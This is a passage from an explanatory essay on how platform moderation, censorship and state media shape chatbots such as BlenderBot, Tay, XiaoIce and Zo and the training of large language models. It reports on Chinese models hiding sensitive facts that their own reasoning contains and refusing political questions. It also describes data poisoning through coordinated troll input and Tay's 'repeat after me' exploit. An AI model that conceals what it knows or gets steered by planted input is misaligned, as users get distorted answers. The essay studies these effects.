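| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
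| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a method that considered the writer's other messages also identified bad messages more accurately than one that judged each message alone. The best method in the simulation caught 83% of the troll examples, but it also removed a lot of good data, since only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

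Against gaslight trolls, filtering was worse than not filtering, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of their kind of message. Ju and colleagues expect platforms to differ in their mix of troll types, and therefore in which method works best. They cite Tay and XiaoIce as an example. A filter tuned on one platform's trolls may therefore fail on another's.

The methods also assume that most people's labels are right. A user who honestly disagrees with the majority, perhaps because they use a word differently, can look just like a troll. The simulation couldn't measure this, since every message in it had one correct label.

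### What BlenderBot's hostile users were good for

Meta used the conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed about 30% of participants as hostile. 31% of users rated something, but they rated fewer than 5% of the chatbot's replies. Training a smaller version directly on those ratings brought no significant gain. Training a scoring model on users' ratings, crowdworkers' judgements and safety data, and then using it to rate all the replies, worked much better.

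For the full-sized model, Meta also threw out positively rated examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Real users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked slightly fewer. The crowdworkers' comparison used only conversations that had been safe up to that point, so it doesn't show how the chatbot handled hostile users.

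Experiments with the smaller version suggest that training for approval isn't enough to make a chatbot safe. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of its replies were safe before it trained on the scoring model's ratings and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues then took conversations in which the chatbot had answered unsafely and replaced its answers with polite attempts to change the subject. They also taught it not to change the subject in harmless conversations. After training on both kinds of example, 99.6% of its replies in the most hostile conversations were safe, and the scoring model rated its replies as highly as before.

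A developer can ignore a troll's ratings and still learn from the troll's messages. If the platform suspends the troll, the developer loses both. The chatbot is then less likely to learn bad behavior, but the developer has less material for teaching it to cope with trolls.

Even helpful users send messages that a developer should learn from only in part. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, use a language model to split each piece of feedback into parts. If a user corrects a fact, asks for a comparison with a kitchen and then requests an unrelated poem, the system learns the correction as a general rule, learns to use the comparison only where it fits, and learns nothing from the poem request. The method does well on two tests of learning from user feedback, but it only sorts the feedback it receives, so it can't recover missing complaints.

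### Whose reactions count

Developers can get reactions only from people who were allowed to sign up and still have an account. BlenderBot 3's terms excluded minors and people outside the United States, so neither group could affect what Meta's researchers counted as a good reply. There were good reasons for those rules, including the need for consent to publish conversations. But a chatbot trained on the ratings of American adults may do badly with people who have different manners or a different sense of humour.

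Suspensions are harder to notice, because they depend on how people behave. Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot, and 600 like it. Of the 400 who don't, 100 say so with insults, and the platform suspends them. In the next round, the same 600 like the chatbot and only 300 dislike it, so its approval rises from 60% to 67% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If the developer had released a new version in the meantime, they would credit it for the rise.

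An A/B test avoids that mistake, since both versions lose the same kinds of people. But it still shows only which version the remaining users prefer. If the 100 suspended users hated being lectured by the chatbot and the others don't mind it, the test might favour the version that lectures more.

Real-name rules may deter people from rating answers as well as from posting. If some users hesitate to give a thumbs-down to an answer that praises the government, the developer might conclude that people were happy with the answer.

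Publicity also affects who turns up. Before BlenderBot 3's launch, a small advertising campaign brought in users who were much less hostile and rarely discussed divisive politics. After the launch and the press coverage, many more conversations were about politics or Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier text game in which players earned points for playing their characters well, and most behaved. Design and publicity can therefore change the mix of reactions even if the sign-up rules stay the same.

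Some people may also coordinate false feedback to mislead a chatbot, which gives developers another reason to filter out reactions from users they don't trust. A filter that removes users who often disagree with the rest becomes less reliable on a platform that has already suspended many dissenters, because the few who remain will look even more unusual.

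## XiaoIce, Tay and related bots: similar designs on different platforms

Tay and XiaoIce are the best-known evidence for the idea that censorship can keep a chatbot polite. Microsoft built both with the personality of a young woman. XiaoIce lasted for years on censored Chinese platforms, while Tay lasted a day on Twitter. But the bots differed in many ways besides platform, and Microsoft has published much more about how XiaoIce learned than about how Tay did.

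### How XiaoIce chose its replies

XiaoIce took most of its replies from its own past conversations. Zhou and colleagues describe several checks that a reply had to pass before XiaoIce could use it.

Microsoft made the first check before a message and its reply entered the database. Software labelled the pair with its topic, the speaker's mood and opinion and, for known users, details such as age and interests. Microsoft used these labels to judge which replies suited XiaoIce's persona. When someone wrote to XiaoIce, the system scored candidate replies on how well they fitted the message, the conversation so far and the persona. The scoring model had learned from examples graded 0 to 2, where 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation and 2 meant it was sympathetic and likely to keep the conversation going. XiaoIce then picked at random from the candidates above a set score. If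 no candidate scored high enough, or the user's message contained something improper, it used a reply Microsoft's staff had written in advance, such as a suggestion to change the subject.

Microsoft based XiaoIce's persona on how its better-behaved users talked. It collected the conversations of millions of people and sorted those people by whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the people it considered desirable were young women, so it made the persona a young woman. The sorting shows that plenty of rude language had got past whatever moderation those conversations went through.

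A chatbot can store an insult without learning to say it. Suppose a user calls XiaoIce an idiot and XiaoIce answers with a joke. If the system stores the insult as the message and the joke as the reply, the insult only helps it find the joke the next time someone is rude. XiaoIce would learn to say the insult only if the system also stored users' answers to XiaoIce as possible replies. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether it did. If it didn't, users on any platform could hardly have taught XiaoIce to swear by swearing at it.

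Their paper describes XiaoIce as it was in 2018, and parts of that system are newer than Tay. The neural network that writes new replies arrived with XiaoIce's fifth generation in August 2017. When Tay failed in March 2016, XiaoIce was still retrieving existing text, and its filters may have been weaker than in 2018. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) wanted such a bot to learn continuously from its users and recognise inappropriate information, but these goals don't show how well XiaoIce met them in any given year.

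### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and several other apps on 23 March 2016. People soon began sending it racist and misogynistic remarks. By the next day it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

In a statement to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised. Fortune (2016) reported that he wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't explain what the oversight was.

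Walker (2016), writing in Reason, describes an obvious weakness in Tay, which would post whatever a user wrote after telling it "repeat after me". This trick would work even on a bot that learned nothing from its conversations. Tay also produced offensive posts that nobody had dictated, according to eWeek, and those might have come from what it had learned that day.

How much Twitter's users taught Tay depends on how many of its offensive posts were of each kind. Outsiders can't count them because Microsoft deleted many of the posts, as Fortune (2016) noted the same week. Screenshots of many survive, but people took them because the posts were shocking, and a screenshot of a reply may leave out the instruction that produced it.

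Microsoft never published how Tay learned, and it declined to tell NPR (2016) how it wrote the algorithm. A post on Ftrain describes Tay as copying bits of users' messages into a database of stock phrases and rearranging them. If that is right, one user's slur could soon appear in a reply to somebody else. But Walker reports that one of Tay's developers had told BuzzFeed that the more someone talked to Tay, the more it could "speak to you in a way that's more appropriate". This could mean that Tay adapted to each person separately, in which case trolls would mainly have spoiled their own conversations.

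Microsoft has also not published how soon a message could affect Tay's replies, which filters Tay had, how many accounts took part in the attack or whether what Tay learned on Twitter carried over to the other apps. It accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, but that second release provided no information on these points.

### The argument that censorship protected XiaoIce

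Within days of Tay's failure, Peter Bright suggested in Ars Technica (quoted by Santa Clara University) that Chinese censorship might explain why XiaoIce had not failed in the same way. He argued that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because such messages "would be deleted anyway", and that Chinese users restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts. In terms of the selection function, he thought censorship lowered both the chance that people would write a harmful message and the chance that it would reach XiaoIce. He offered this as a tempting intuition, not a finding.

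The claim about deletion doesn't fit how XiaoIce responded to politically sensitive messages. CNN's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot won't talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reports that when reporters asked XiaoIce about Tiananmen, Xi Jinping and the Dalai Lama in November 2016, it avoided all three subjects. When it received a message containing the words "topple the Communist Party", XiaoIce asked whether the user thought it was stupid, since they would take a screenshot of any answer (Lui, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, 2016). The platform had not deleted these messages, and XiaoIce's own software deflected them.

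Some of the people who tested XiaoIce were unusual users, including a dissident living in Germany whose messages WeChat may not have filtered. But WeChat blocked almost nothing in one-to-one chats that year, even for mainland accounts. If it treated chats with XiaoIce like other private chats, a user in Shanghai could have sent the same questions.

Censorship probably affected XiaoIce more through the web text in its database. Censors had already deleted many political posts from the Chinese sites that Microsoft first used to fill it, so a bot that drew its replies from that text would have had few opinions about Tiananmen to repeat. This is a better version of Bright's argument, but it does more to explain XiaoIce's lack of political opinions than its lack of the racism and misogyny that made Tay notorious. The WeChat keyword filter that Citizen Lab tested in 2016 also mostly blocked political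 terms.

The main remaining way censorship could have kept slurs away from XiaoIce is by making users cautious. Nobody has measured how cautious its users were, but some wrote freely. Zhou and colleagues reprint a conversation in which a user calls XiaoIce shameless, a liar and a rogue, and XiaoIce jokes back. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* describes sexually explicit exchanges. People who felt free to write this way might still have avoided racist or political abuse, so this evidence weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

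It is also hard to know how often XiaoIce went wrong. It had held more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015. If one in a million had gone as badly as Tay's, that would be more than 10,000 bad conversations, most probably seen only by the user. Censors could also have removed posts complaining about the worst political conversations. Moderation can therefore make a chatbot look better behaved than it is, as well as change what it learns.

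### Other reasons why XiaoIce might have lasted

At least four other differences between the two bots could explain the outcome.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship and cautious users | Chinese censors delete political posts, and users risk losing their accounts | Political questions still reached XiaoIce, and WeChat's keyword filter mostly ignored other kinds of abuse |
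| XiaoIce's own topic filters | Microsoft told Lui that it had them, and CNN got evasive answers | Microsoft did not name the topics or say when it had added the filters |
| Private chat instead of public posts | Tay answered in public, while many of XiaoIce's conversations had no audience | XiaoIce also ran on Weibo and in group chats, and users posted millions of its conversations |
| A coordinated attack on Tay | Microsoft blamed one | Microsoft published no count of the accounts or messages involved |
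| Different designs | Tay repeated text on command, while XiaoIce filtered its database and scored its replies | Microsoft never published Tay's design |

The evidence is most direct for XiaoIce's topic filters, since Microsoft confirmed that they existed and outsiders saw them work in tests. They seem to have been broad, as XiaoIce wouldn't even discuss Donald Trump, then the American president-elect. TechStory (2016) reports that it also "blacklisted" users who kept pressing it on forbidden subjects, which would have removed persistent troublemakers much as a platform's suspensions do. But the tests took place eight months after Tay's failure, and Microsoft could have added or tightened some filters in response to it. Evasive answers about Tiananmen also don't prove that XiaoIce would have avoided a racist joke.

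A strong developer filter makes it hard to see what the platform contributes. Suppose people send 1,000 slurs to a chatbot. The platform stops half of them, and the developer's filters catch 99% of the rest, so five get into the database. Ten would get in without the platform's filter, and 500 without the developer's. An outsider who saw only the five could credit censorship for the low number, though it was mostly due to the developer's filters.

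*TayTweets with Trolls*, a student essay from Harvard University, blames Microsoft's choice of a public medium for exposing Tay to trolls. A public reply gives a troll an audience and shows everyone else which trick worked, while in a private chat each troll has to discover the trick alone or hear about it elsewhere. This could explain why Tay's trouble grew so quickly, but XiaoIce was also publicly visible. Users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours of its launch, and by August 2015 they had publicly posted more than six million of its conversations. If XiaoIce had often said outrageous things, some of those posts would probably have shown it.

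Publicity makes it harder to tell whether an attack was coordinated, because people who see a trick succeed and copy it can look like an organised group even if they have never spoken to one another. The Ftrain post leaves open whether Tay's abusers were "acting together or separately". The distinction matters for moderation because a platform might detect and suspend a group of linked accounts, but it would struggle to stop thousands of unconnected people who had all read the same tweet.

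Simple precautions might have prevented much of what happened to Tay. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst quoted in Fortune at the time, said that Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed Tay's range of replies or checked them by hand for the first few days. Any of these would have worked on Twitter without a censor's help. Microsoft had also had almost two years to find and fix XiaoIce's faults, while Tay had only just been released to the public.

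### The bots that Tencent removed

Censorship didn't stop Chinese chatbots from giving forbidden answers. In March 2017, Tencent's messaging app QQ introduced two bots, a penguin named BabyQ and a girl named XiaoBing, according to BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*. XiaoBing is XiaoIce's Chinese name. By August, users were sharing screenshots in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing said its dream was to go to America. Tencent took both bots offline.

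Reuters could not verify some of the images, including one in which BabyQ called the political system corrupt and useless (*Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, 2017). When reporters tried BabyQ on its developer's website, it offered to change the topic. The version of XiaoBing on WeChat said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. Reuters tested that version only after the scandal, when Microsoft might already have changed it, so its answer doesn't establish that XiaoBing behaved differently on QQ and on WeChat.

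In the South China Morning Post's *My China Dream is moving to the United States*, a representative of Turing Robot, which developed BabyQ with Tencent, said the company censored conversations containing sensitive words. BabyQ's answers therefore seem to have got past both the restrictions on what Chinese users could write and the developer's own filter. A word filter can easily miss an answer like "no", which is offensive only because of the question before it.

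The answers may not have come from users. A bot that picks a plausible reply from a database could say "no" to a question about the Party because many people say "no" to questions that begin in the same way. A wish to go to America is common on the web and harmless in most conversations. Neither developer published where the replies came from, so the case doesn't show that users taught the bots to criticise the government, only that a bot on a moderated platform can still give unapproved answers.

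What counts as a chatbot failure depends on the platform. Nobody would have withdrawn a chatbot from Twitter for saying it didn't love a political party. Scandal counts for China and the United States therefore measure different things, and XiaoBing's trouble on QQ is little evidence of whether it would have repeated the kind of abuse that led to Tay's shutdown.

### How platforms changed the bot's developers

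XiaoIce had trouble with platforms from the start. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that Microsoft put 100,000 copies of it on WeChat in 2014 and that WeChat deleted almost all of them within days. According to China Daily (2014), Tencent accused Microsoft of creating spam accounts and getting users to add the bot to group chats, which Microsoft denied. MobyGeek's *To Tighten Online Speech Censorship, WeChat Bans Microsoft’s Chinese Chatbot* mentions screenshots from 2014 in which the bot used "lewd language". XiaoIce's early problems never attracted as much attention abroad as Tay's.

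QQ later let XiaoIce back, but WeChat removed it again in 2019. According to Sixth Tone, the bot had taken part in several political and sexual conversations that China's regulators considered unacceptable. Li Di, who led its team, said the developers had responded by building "an enormous filter system", which kept the bot away from certain subjects, especially sex and politics, and made it "dumber". Some devoted users felt betrayed by the change.

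A platform can protect a chatbot from bad text by blocking that text, but it can also threaten to remove the chatbot, so the developer builds stricter filters. Bright's argument leaves out this second effect. The filters are part of the software, so they remain when it moves to another platform. If Microsoft had moved the heavily filtered XiaoIce to an uncensored platform, the chatbot would still have avoided many political topics, even though the rules that led to the filters no longer applied.

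ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the companies that have closed companion chatbots to comply with China's newest rules, Fortune (2026) reports. Since 15 July 2026, AI platforms in China may not generate content that could manipulate users' feelings and lead them into questionable decisions, or that might cause extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. Closing a chatbot also ends the supply of new conversations its developer could learn from.

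### Rinna, Zo and Lee Luda

Microsoft also released relatives of XiaoIce in countries without Chinese-style censorship. Rinna, the Japanese version, appeared in the summer of 2015 and ran on the messaging app LINE. Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016) notes that it met with widespread approval, and asks why English speakers were so quick to corrupt their bot when Chinese and Japanese users had never given the idea much thought. Rinna's success suggests that a bot of this kind can do well without such censorship.

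Rinna doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, because several fit it at once. It talked to people in a messaging app, it used XiaoIce's technology, and nobody is known to have organised an attack on it. Japanese users may also have had different ideas of what was funny, and the bot itself differed somewhat because Microsoft designed a separate persona for each region.

In the United States, Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo, which was active from 2016 to 2019. Microsoft built Zo to shut down conversations about contentious subjects such as politics and religion, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. If a user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". An early tester described it as either "a censored Tay" or an English version of XiaoIce, according to another report in the database. Zhou and colleagues report that Microsoft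 had launched XiaoIce itself in the United States, on Facebook Messenger.

Zo lasted about three years among the same American public that had ruined Tay in a day. This supports the view that a developer's own filters and design can do what Bright thought censorship had done. But Zo also talked mostly in private chats, Microsoft knew by then what kind of abuse to expect, and corrupting a Microsoft chatbot was no longer novel. A bot that refuses to discuss religion at all also turns away a user who wants to talk about a family wedding at a mosque, not just one who wants to insult Muslims.

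South Korea's Lee Luda shows that private conversation is not safe training material. The startup Scatter Lab released the bot, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The company had built it from private messages between couples and friends that users had uploaded to its dating-advice app. Within weeks Lee Luda was making hateful remarks about minorities, and Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company for using the messages without proper consent.

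People write things to a partner that they would never post in public, and no moderator is likely to remove them. Private messages can therefore be less filtered than public posts as training data. Privacy gives trolls less of an audience and protects a bot from crowds, but it does not remove prejudice from the text the bot learns from. Tay's defenders and critics tend to treat privacy as protection and overlook this limit. Users also deliberately provoked Lee Luda, so the private messages it learned from may not account for everything it said.

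### What a fair comparison would have held fixed

Tay failed and XiaoIce lasted, but any difference between them could be the cause. The other cases narrow the possibilities somewhat. Rinna and Zo suggest that a chatbot can last without state censorship, and the bots on QQ show that censorship doesn't reliably prevent forbidden answers. Censorship may still have reduced the abuse that reached XiaoIce, perhaps by a lot, but these cases can't show how much because nobody knows what the same users would have sent XiaoIce without it.

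A fair test would have compared two copies of one chatbot, with the same database, learning method and filters, on platforms that differed only in their moderation. Both copies would have needed similar users, the same mix of public and private conversations and the same attack. The testers would also have had to define a bad reply beforehand and check a random sample of each copy's conversations, since relying on scandals would favour the platform where people share fewer screenshots. Repeating the test with the developer's filters switched off would have shown how much each kind of filter contributed.

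Microsoft couldn't have run that experiment on the Chinese public, but it could have run partial versions. Tay talked to people on several apps at the same time, so Microsoft might be able to tell from the logs whether Tay behaved as badly in private chats as it did on Twitter. That comparison would at least hold the design fixed. Microsoft could also have compared what mainland and foreign accounts sent to XiaoIce in the same WeChat groups, because WeChat's filter for group chats didn't apply to accounts with foreign phone numbers. People with foreign numbers probably differ in other ways, but if the mainland accounts had sent just as many slurs, it would have been hard to attribute XiaoIce's good behavior to censorship.

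## State control of the press and the web, and its trace in language models

Researchers have trained the same software on Chinese texts subject to different degrees of state control, and have asked finished models the same political questions in different languages. The results are the best-measured evidence of how filtered text affects a language model. They are not evidence about chatbots that learn live, because nearly all of these systems learned in batches, from text collected months or years earlier, and then stopped learning. Nobody ever ran a similar comparison with XiaoIce, with one copy on a censored platform and another on an uncensored one.

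A state can add text as well as remove it. Suppose people would write 60 neutral articles and 40 critical ones about a leader. If censors remove 30 of the critical articles, the critical share falls from 40% to 14%. If the state instead publishes 30 flattering articles and removes none, the share falls to 31%. If it does both, the share falls to 10%.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares software trained on Chinese Wikipedia with software trained on Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the site returned an error.

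Chinese Wikipedia has no such rules, but censorship has affected it too. China blocked the whole site in May 2015, and it lost about 3 million page views a day. After an earlier block in 2005, even people outside the mainland contributed less, probably because they had fewer readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive to developers.

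The software in question was a set of word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers (300 in this case) so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Yang and Roberts scored each political term t by its average similarity to a set of positive words P minus its average similarity to a set of negative words N:

s(t) = mean cos(t, P) − mean cos(t, N)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is higher for words used in more similar ways. In one test, the positive words meant stability and prosperity and the negative ones meant chaos and decline, a contrast that Chinese propaganda often draws between China and the West. The other test used a general dictionary of positive and negative words. The table gives the difference between the two encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike portrayed the term more negatively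 than Wikipedia did. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Terms about | Stability against chaos | Positive against negative words in general |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

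The last row doesn't fit the pattern, since dissidents looked better on Baidu Baike than on Wikipedia when measured with the general dictionary. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little about them for the software to learn any firm association. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to 12 of the 18 people they checked. Removing text about someone doesn't necessarily give a model negative associations with that person, and may leave it with no clear associations at all.

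Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained three kinds of classifier on the same hand-labelled headlines and changed only the embeddings. The choice of encyclopedia made little difference to overall accuracy. The best classifier got 82.8% right with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, so a developer who compared only accuracy scores would have picked the censored encyclopedia. But the mistakes differed. With Baidu Baike, the classifiers tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than with Wikipedia, and headlines about people the Party admires more positively. One classifier labelled a headline about the Taiwanese president's hope for democracy in Hong Kong as negative, while both the Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive.

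The comparison cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the sites also have different editors and readers. Language models now learn their own embeddings during training, so this tool is outdated, but the models still learn from text that states have shaped.

### State-written text in a training set

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl, for Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning text that the state had written or selected. They had two collections of such media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

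They compared these with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. Two assistants read sample pairs to set the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs just above it involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. When Waight and colleagues ran a similar search using Chinese Wikipedia articles, they found a twelfth as many matches. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by the same researchers, gives a ratio of 41 to 1, but that figure comes from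 counting web addresses rather than matching text.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other pages, often next to unrelated material, because websites copy one another. A developer who tried to keep state media out of a Chinese training set by blocking a list of official sites would still let most of it in.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested whether those models had memorized state phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the last ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other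 phrases. The state phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data, but this doesn't show that they changed the models' answers to political questions.

Waight and colleagues repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

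### What 6,400 articles did to a small model

To find out whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues needed a model that had seen little of it. They chose Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its training data. They trained separate copies further on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
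- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same period
- a random sample of CulturaX without any text that matched state-coordinated media

They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same training in following English instructions. Then they asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version of Llama without the extra Chinese text.

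After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news had a weaker effect, as did the sample from CulturaX. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX both answered yes. Training on 64,000 unscripted articles changed the answer to a hybrid system, and training on 64,000 scripted articles changed it to a democracy.

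The scripted and unscripted articles cover much the same events, so the difference between them is the best evidence that the state's wording matters, beyond the subject or the language. The CulturaX sample contains no known state-coordinated text, but it is a limited baseline because much of it comes from a web that Chinese censors had already filtered. The experiment therefore has no uncensored Chinese text for comparison.

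The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers changed, not by how much. A slightly warmer description of a minister counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A chatbot that learned from Chinese posts might therefore answer Japanese users differently too.

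Waight and colleagues warn that their experiment shows a plausible mechanism but may not resemble commercial training. Their model was trained on the state text last, and models tend to retain recent text best. In commercial training, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. But the newest posts also come last for a chatbot that keeps training on them, so the experiment may be a better guide to online learning than to the commercial models it was meant to explain.

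### The same question in two languages

If state media affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, because answers draw most heavily on training text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it was not.

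With a language model as the judge, the Chinese answer won 72.6% of the comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Waight and colleagues then extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so that one government's media policy can affect most of what people write in that language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country in the local language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable or the local-language answers were slightly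 more critical. The pattern held when they replaced English with Spanish, and it did not appear when they asked in the same languages about the United States or China instead.

This is a correlation, and press freedom isn't the only difference between Turkmenistan and Norway. There is far less text online in Turkmen than in Norwegian, for example. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence on models in languages that are rare in training data, so a controlled press may affect models more when the language has little text online.

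Nearly all the models in the paper had been retired by the time *Nature* published it, after almost a year and a half of review, so the researchers ran the audits again. Good Authority reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, reports that every newer model tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence language models in this way, but they expect governments to try.

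### China's rules for developers

Chinese developers face direct rules as well as a censored web. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under these rules, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers must ensure their training data is lawful, and must prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining models. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services completed that process.

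The regulator checks that companies comply. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against what it called the abuse of AI technology. According to its own account, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Other companies improved their software for recognising and blocking sensitive content.

Choosing which pages to collect is a developer filter, even if a regulator asked for it. Chinese platforms have already applied the environment filter by then, so a Chinese model learns from text that has been through two political filters. Its developer can inspect only the filter it applied itself.

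### Refusals by Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered subjects that China had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

| Model | Tested in | Share of Chinese-language questions refused |
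|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model's response described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. Responses from others cast doubt on whether a dissident really was one, or described internet censorship as lawful management of the internet.

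Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than deliberate restriction. If the censored Chinese web were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused many questions in English too. Much of the difference between Chinese and American models must therefore come from something that Chinese developers did and American developers did not.

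A developer filter could include choices about training data. A developer who removed articles on Tiananmen from both the Chinese and the English training text would produce a model with a small gap between the two languages. A small gap is therefore good evidence that the environment filter is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against a developer filter.

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, for which information was available on Baidu's censored search engine. Chinese models refused these much less often and came closer to the American ones. This makes it unlikely that they refuse sensitive questions because they are less capable or generally more cautious. Missing training text could still explain the refusals, because censors remove more text about sensitive subjects than about harmless ones.

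The form of the answers is another clue. A model with no training data about an event would probably guess or answer vaguely. A polite apology followed by an offer to change the subject looks more like the result of post-training or an output filter. Completely wrong answers are harder to interpret. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may have lacked information about him, or it may have learned to avoid the truth.

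The timing of releases is also weak evidence that regulation causes refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested was released before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused the least of the Chinese models. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain its greater openness. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

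Their results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, who mostly measured how favourable a model's answers were, not whether it refused to answer. Training text that praises a government can make answers more favourable without teaching the model to refuse questions, and rules for developers can cause refusals even where the training text would have allowed an answer.

### What DeepSeek knows and does not say

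DeepSeek has attracted the most study, partly because anyone can download and run its models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises several of the results. R1dacted ran DeepSeek-R1 on the researchers' own machines, where filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect it, and the model still censored itself. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared the reasoning the model writes before answering with its answers, and found sensitive facts in the reasoning that were missing or reworded in the answers.

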